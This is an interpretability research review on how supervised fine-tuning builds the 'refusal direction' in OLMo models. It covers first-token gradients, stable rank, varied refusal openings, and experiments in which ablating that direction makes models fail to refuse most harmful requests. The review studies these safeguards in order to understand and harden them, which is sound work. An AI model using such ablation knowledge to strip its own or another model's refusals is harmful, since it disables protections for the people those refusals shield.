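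Mismatched weights are unlikely to explain the low cosine, because SFT preserved much of another representation. After SFT, directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had a cosine of 0.757 with their pretrained versions, and later stages hardly changed them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training builds the refusal direction mostly from scratch, with only a weak precursor in the base model. But a low cosine doesn't rule out reuse, because the new direction could combine old features.

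### From a shared opening to a shared direction

Labunets proposes that the refusal direction comes from the way SFT trains the first token of each refusal. Just before the answer, the model's last layer has an activation $h$. Every token $k$ in the vocabulary has its own output vector $w_k$, and the model scores the token mainly by the dot product of $w_k$ and $h$. It then converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the example answer begins with token $r$, the loss on that token is $-\log p_r$, and its gradient with respect to the activation is

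$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

The sum is the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation toward the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from that average.

Suppose the output vectors are (4, 0) for "I", (0, 4) for "Sorry" and (−1, −1) for "Sure", and the model is almost certain to begin its answers to two harmful requests with "Sure". If both example refusals begin with "I", training pushes both activations along (4, 0) − (−1, −1) = (5, 1). If the second refusal begins with "Sorry" instead, training pushes the second activation along (0, 4) − (−1, −1) = (1, 5), and the cosine between the two pushes falls from 1 to 0.38.

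The subject of the request affects the gradient only through the model's existing predictions. Training on refusals that all begin with "I" therefore pushes the activations for requests about burglary, malware and fraud in similar directions. Answers to harmless requests begin in many different ways, so training on them should push activations in less similar directions. Over many examples, the average activation on harmful prompts would move away from the average on harmless ones along roughly one line, and the difference between those averages is the refusal direction.

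This account is simplified. Training changes the model's weights, and the activations change only as a result. The formula also describes the last layer. The directions that best control refusal are in the middle of the network, so the effect of a repeated opening would have to carry back through several layers.

### Stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of pushes is, Labunets uses the stable rank. Put one vector per training example in the rows of a matrix $M$, and let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. The stable rank is

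$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The numerator is the total squared length of the rows, and the denominator is the largest part of that total that lies along any one direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows are parallel and 8 if they are spread equally over eight perpendicular directions.

The same measure can describe the openings themselves. Give each refusal a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and a 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values are then the number of times each token occurs, so for $N$ refusals the formula becomes

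$$\text{sr} = \frac{N}{\text{count of the most common first token}}$$

For 80 refusals with the same opening, the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If eight openings appear ten times each, it is 80/10 = 8. But if one of the eight appears 73 times and the others once each, it is only 80/73, or about 1.1, so a few unusual refusals in a large dataset would make little difference to the stable rank.

Chat models' own refusals are highly concentrated by this measure. In Qi and colleagues' test, 96.1 percent of Llama 2's answers opened with one of two phrases, both starting with "I", so the stable rank of the answers' first tokens was at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04.

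The pushes vary less than the openings because each push also includes the same movement away from what the model already expects. In the example with "I" and "Sorry", the openings have a stable rank of 2, while the pushes, (5, 1) and (1, 5), have a stable rank of 52/36, or about 1.4.

Labunets observed this in the Instruct model without training it further. Each of 80 harmful prompts received a refusal from a pool of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose as the pool grew, though it soon leveled off at the last layer. For every pool size, it was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at a middle layer as at the last layer. The variety of the openings therefore still affected the gradients several layers before the last.

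There is a mathematical reason to expect this, but only under idealized conditions. If the same linear map carried every example's gradient from one layer to the one before it, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$ in either direction, where $\kappa$ is the ratio between the most and the least that the map stretches any vector. With $\kappa = 2$, a stable rank of 3 would stay between 1, the minimum for any stable rank, and 12. In a real transformer, the map differs from prompt to prompt. Labunets fitted a single map to all 80 examples, and it only partly reproduced the middle-layer gradients.

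### Comparing training steps with the refusal direction

If first-token training produces the refusal direction, a training step on a refusal should move activations along it. Labunets tested this on sets of 60 prompts from AdvBench, WildJailbreak and XSTest. For each prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of an answer, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the original weights.

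Steps toward the model's own refusals moved activations along the refusal direction. Steps toward compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The pattern was clearest at a middle layer and held only partly at the last one. The movements and the refusal-related activations were about equally concentrated, with stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3 out of a possible 60 for 60 examples.

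At the middle layer, the main axis of the movements had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for only about 31 percent of that direction's squared length. Labunets also compared the variation around the two averages. At the last layer, this variation overlapped more for refusals than for the other answers. At the middle layer, the overlap was smaller and depended more on the prompt set than on the type of answer, so some of it probably reflects the subjects of the prompts.

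The opposite movement for random words follows from the gradient formula and is weak evidence about refusal in particular. The finished model already assigns a high probability to "I" after a harmful request, so making almost any other word more likely pushes the activation away from the output vector for "I".

A more serious limitation is that Labunets took these steps in a model that had already learned to refuse. Such a model already has an internal mechanism that produces the word "I" in response to harmful requests, and a training step that makes "I" more likely will tend to use that mechanism, however it first formed. A stronger test would be to take the same steps in the base model from which SFT started and check whether they predict the direction that appears during SFT.

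### Training with one to sixteen openings

Labunets also trained models on refusals with different numbers of openings, which gives more direct evidence of cause. The experiment used 40 harmless chemistry questions that the Instruct model normally answers. Separate copies of the model learned to refuse these questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, spread as evenly as possible:

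| Different openings | Uses of the most common opening | Stable rank of the first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 16 | 3 | 13.3 |

Some copies learned to refuse faster than others, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 percent of the questions. With more openings, the activations behind the refusals were less concentrated and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. Over the course of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions.

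The questions stayed the same while the openings changed, so the experiment is good evidence that the wording of refusals affects their internal form. But the test was small, and the copies needed different amounts of training to reach the same refusal rate. All of them also started from a model that already had a refusal direction. Because the questions were harmless, the experiment can't show where a model's ability to recognize harm comes from.

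An earlier test without fine-tuning gave similar but weaker results. Labunets selected sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals in the WildJailbreak dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings per set. Ablation changed the refusal rate slightly less in sets with more openings. The model's own refusals of these prompts varied much less than those in the dataset, so the difference may have come from the prompts' subjects rather than the variety of openings.

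The mathematical account covers only the first token and only SFT, so it does not explain why ablation has a larger effect after DPO, which trains on whole pairs of answers. These tests also do not show how well varied openings would protect against the removal of several directions at once, and Labunets doubts that they would be a complete defense on their own.

### Why this base model refuses so little

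OLMo's base model almost never refused, which seems to conflict with *Base LLMs refuse too*, in which Kissane and colleagues reported that three base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average. The two experiments used different models, training data, prompts and detectors.

Model size alone can't explain the difference. One of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, has about half as many parameters as OLMo 2 1B, yet it refused often enough for Kissane and colleagues to measure the effect of ablation. The much larger Pythia refused only 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt simply labeled the speakers.

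Pretraining data may explain more. According to Chang and colleagues, most of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining text comes from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus. *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains that its developers drew on pages from 2013 to 2022 and excluded later ones to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. This part of the data should therefore contain very few ChatGPT refusals, whereas Qwen had probably seen instruction data during pretraining.

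However, LLaMA 1 refused often even though it wasn't trained on ChatGPT text, possibly because it had learned from ordinary human writing to say it couldn't do things. OLMo's web text presumably contains plenty of such writing too. A lack of chatbot text might explain why OLMo's base model doesn't refuse in the style of an assistant, but not why it hardly refuses at all.

The prompt format is probably the most important difference, because it affected Pythia so strongly. Kissane and colleagues adapted the format to individual base models, but Labunets describes no such adjustment for OLMo. If the chat markers were unfamiliar to the model, it may not have treated the text as a conversation, which would make refusal less likely.

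The choice of harmful requests seems less important. Labunets used AdvBench, while Kissane and colleagues used JailbreakBench, but AdvBench's requests are blunt and should be easy to recognize as harmful. The Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21 percent of them when the prompt labeled the speakers.

The choice of refusal detector could have raised or lowered the measured refusal rates. Kissane and colleagues searched for stock phrases, while Labunets used WildGuard, which may be less reliable on a base model's rambling text. Still, the difference in detectors seems unlikely to explain why one refusal rate was near one half and the other near zero.

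An inexpensive experiment would settle much of the disagreement between the two studies. Researchers could give OLMo's base model the 100 JailbreakBench requests with plain speaker labels, then with a description of the assistant, and score the answers with both detectors. A large increase in refusals would mean that the results differ mainly because the studies prompted the models differently. If the rate stayed near zero, pretraining would be the more likely explanation. For now, neither study gives a refusal rate for base models in general, because each tested only particular models and prompts.

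### How much changes when the same recipe runs again

All five OLMo checkpoints come from a single project, so some of their properties may depend on the random seed, which can set a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. To measure the seed's effect on safety, Chang and colleagues post-trained 150 models with one billion parameters each. They used 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining runs per dataset and two post-training seeds per run. Every model received the same kind of SFT and DPO as OLMo 2 1B.

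They then collected 20 answers from each model to 3,212 disguised harmful requests and calculated how often it failed to refuse each one. Correlating these rates shows whether two models fail on the same requests. The table gives the averages, corrected for the noise of sampling only 20 answers:

| What two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
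| The same pretraining data, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run therefore mattered much more than changing the post-training seed, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Even repeating a run with its original seed did not reproduce it, because tiny differences in how graphics processors add numbers grew during training. The repeated runs had an average correlation of only 0.844 with the original and with each other.

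The choice of dataset accounted for 49 percent of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are uncertain, and the 95 percent interval for the dataset's share is 12 to 70 percent. A single model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the order differed from that of the six-model averages 23 percent of the time.

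OLMo 2 1B shows similar variation. Chang and colleagues trained one SFT model and ran DPO on it with three seeds. The highest and lowest refusal rates were 2.8 to 7.6 points apart, depending on the test set. In Tülu 3, the overall safety score fell by 2 to 6 points during DPO. That score averages several tests and comes from larger models, so its random variation may be smaller, but a change of a few points in one run is still weak evidence about the effect of a training stage.

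Chang and colleagues studied 12 models from three pretraining runs on the same data. In every model, they found a direction whose removal at least doubled how often the model failed to refuse plain harmful requests. The existence of such a direction is therefore unlikely to be an accident of OLMo's released run.

The direction's measured strength is less dependable. Chang and colleagues also ablated directions taken from the same layer and token position in all 12 models. Models from two of the runs then failed to refuse 90 to 95 percent of plain harmful requests, but those from the third failed to refuse only 43 to 51 percent. When the researchers chose the best layer and position for each model separately, the third run's models failed to refuse about 95 percent or more. A weak effect can therefore mean that researchers took the direction from the wrong layer or position. Labunets tried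 every layer but only one token position, so the smaller effect at OLMo's SFT checkpoint might be partly due to that position.

The same caution applies to the finding that safety text added late in training made OLMo copies keep more of their refusals through DPO. Lu and colleagues repeated post-training with three seeds, but all the OLMo copies came from one pretraining run. Their second experiment, with Pythia, is better evidence that the effect isn't specific to that run.

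Labunets's central result is that SFT produces a working refusal direction and later stages preserve it. This result still needs the same kind of repetition. The base models that Chang and colleagues started from are public, with three runs for each dataset. Researchers could take several of them through SFT and DPO and compare each SFT model with the base model it came from.
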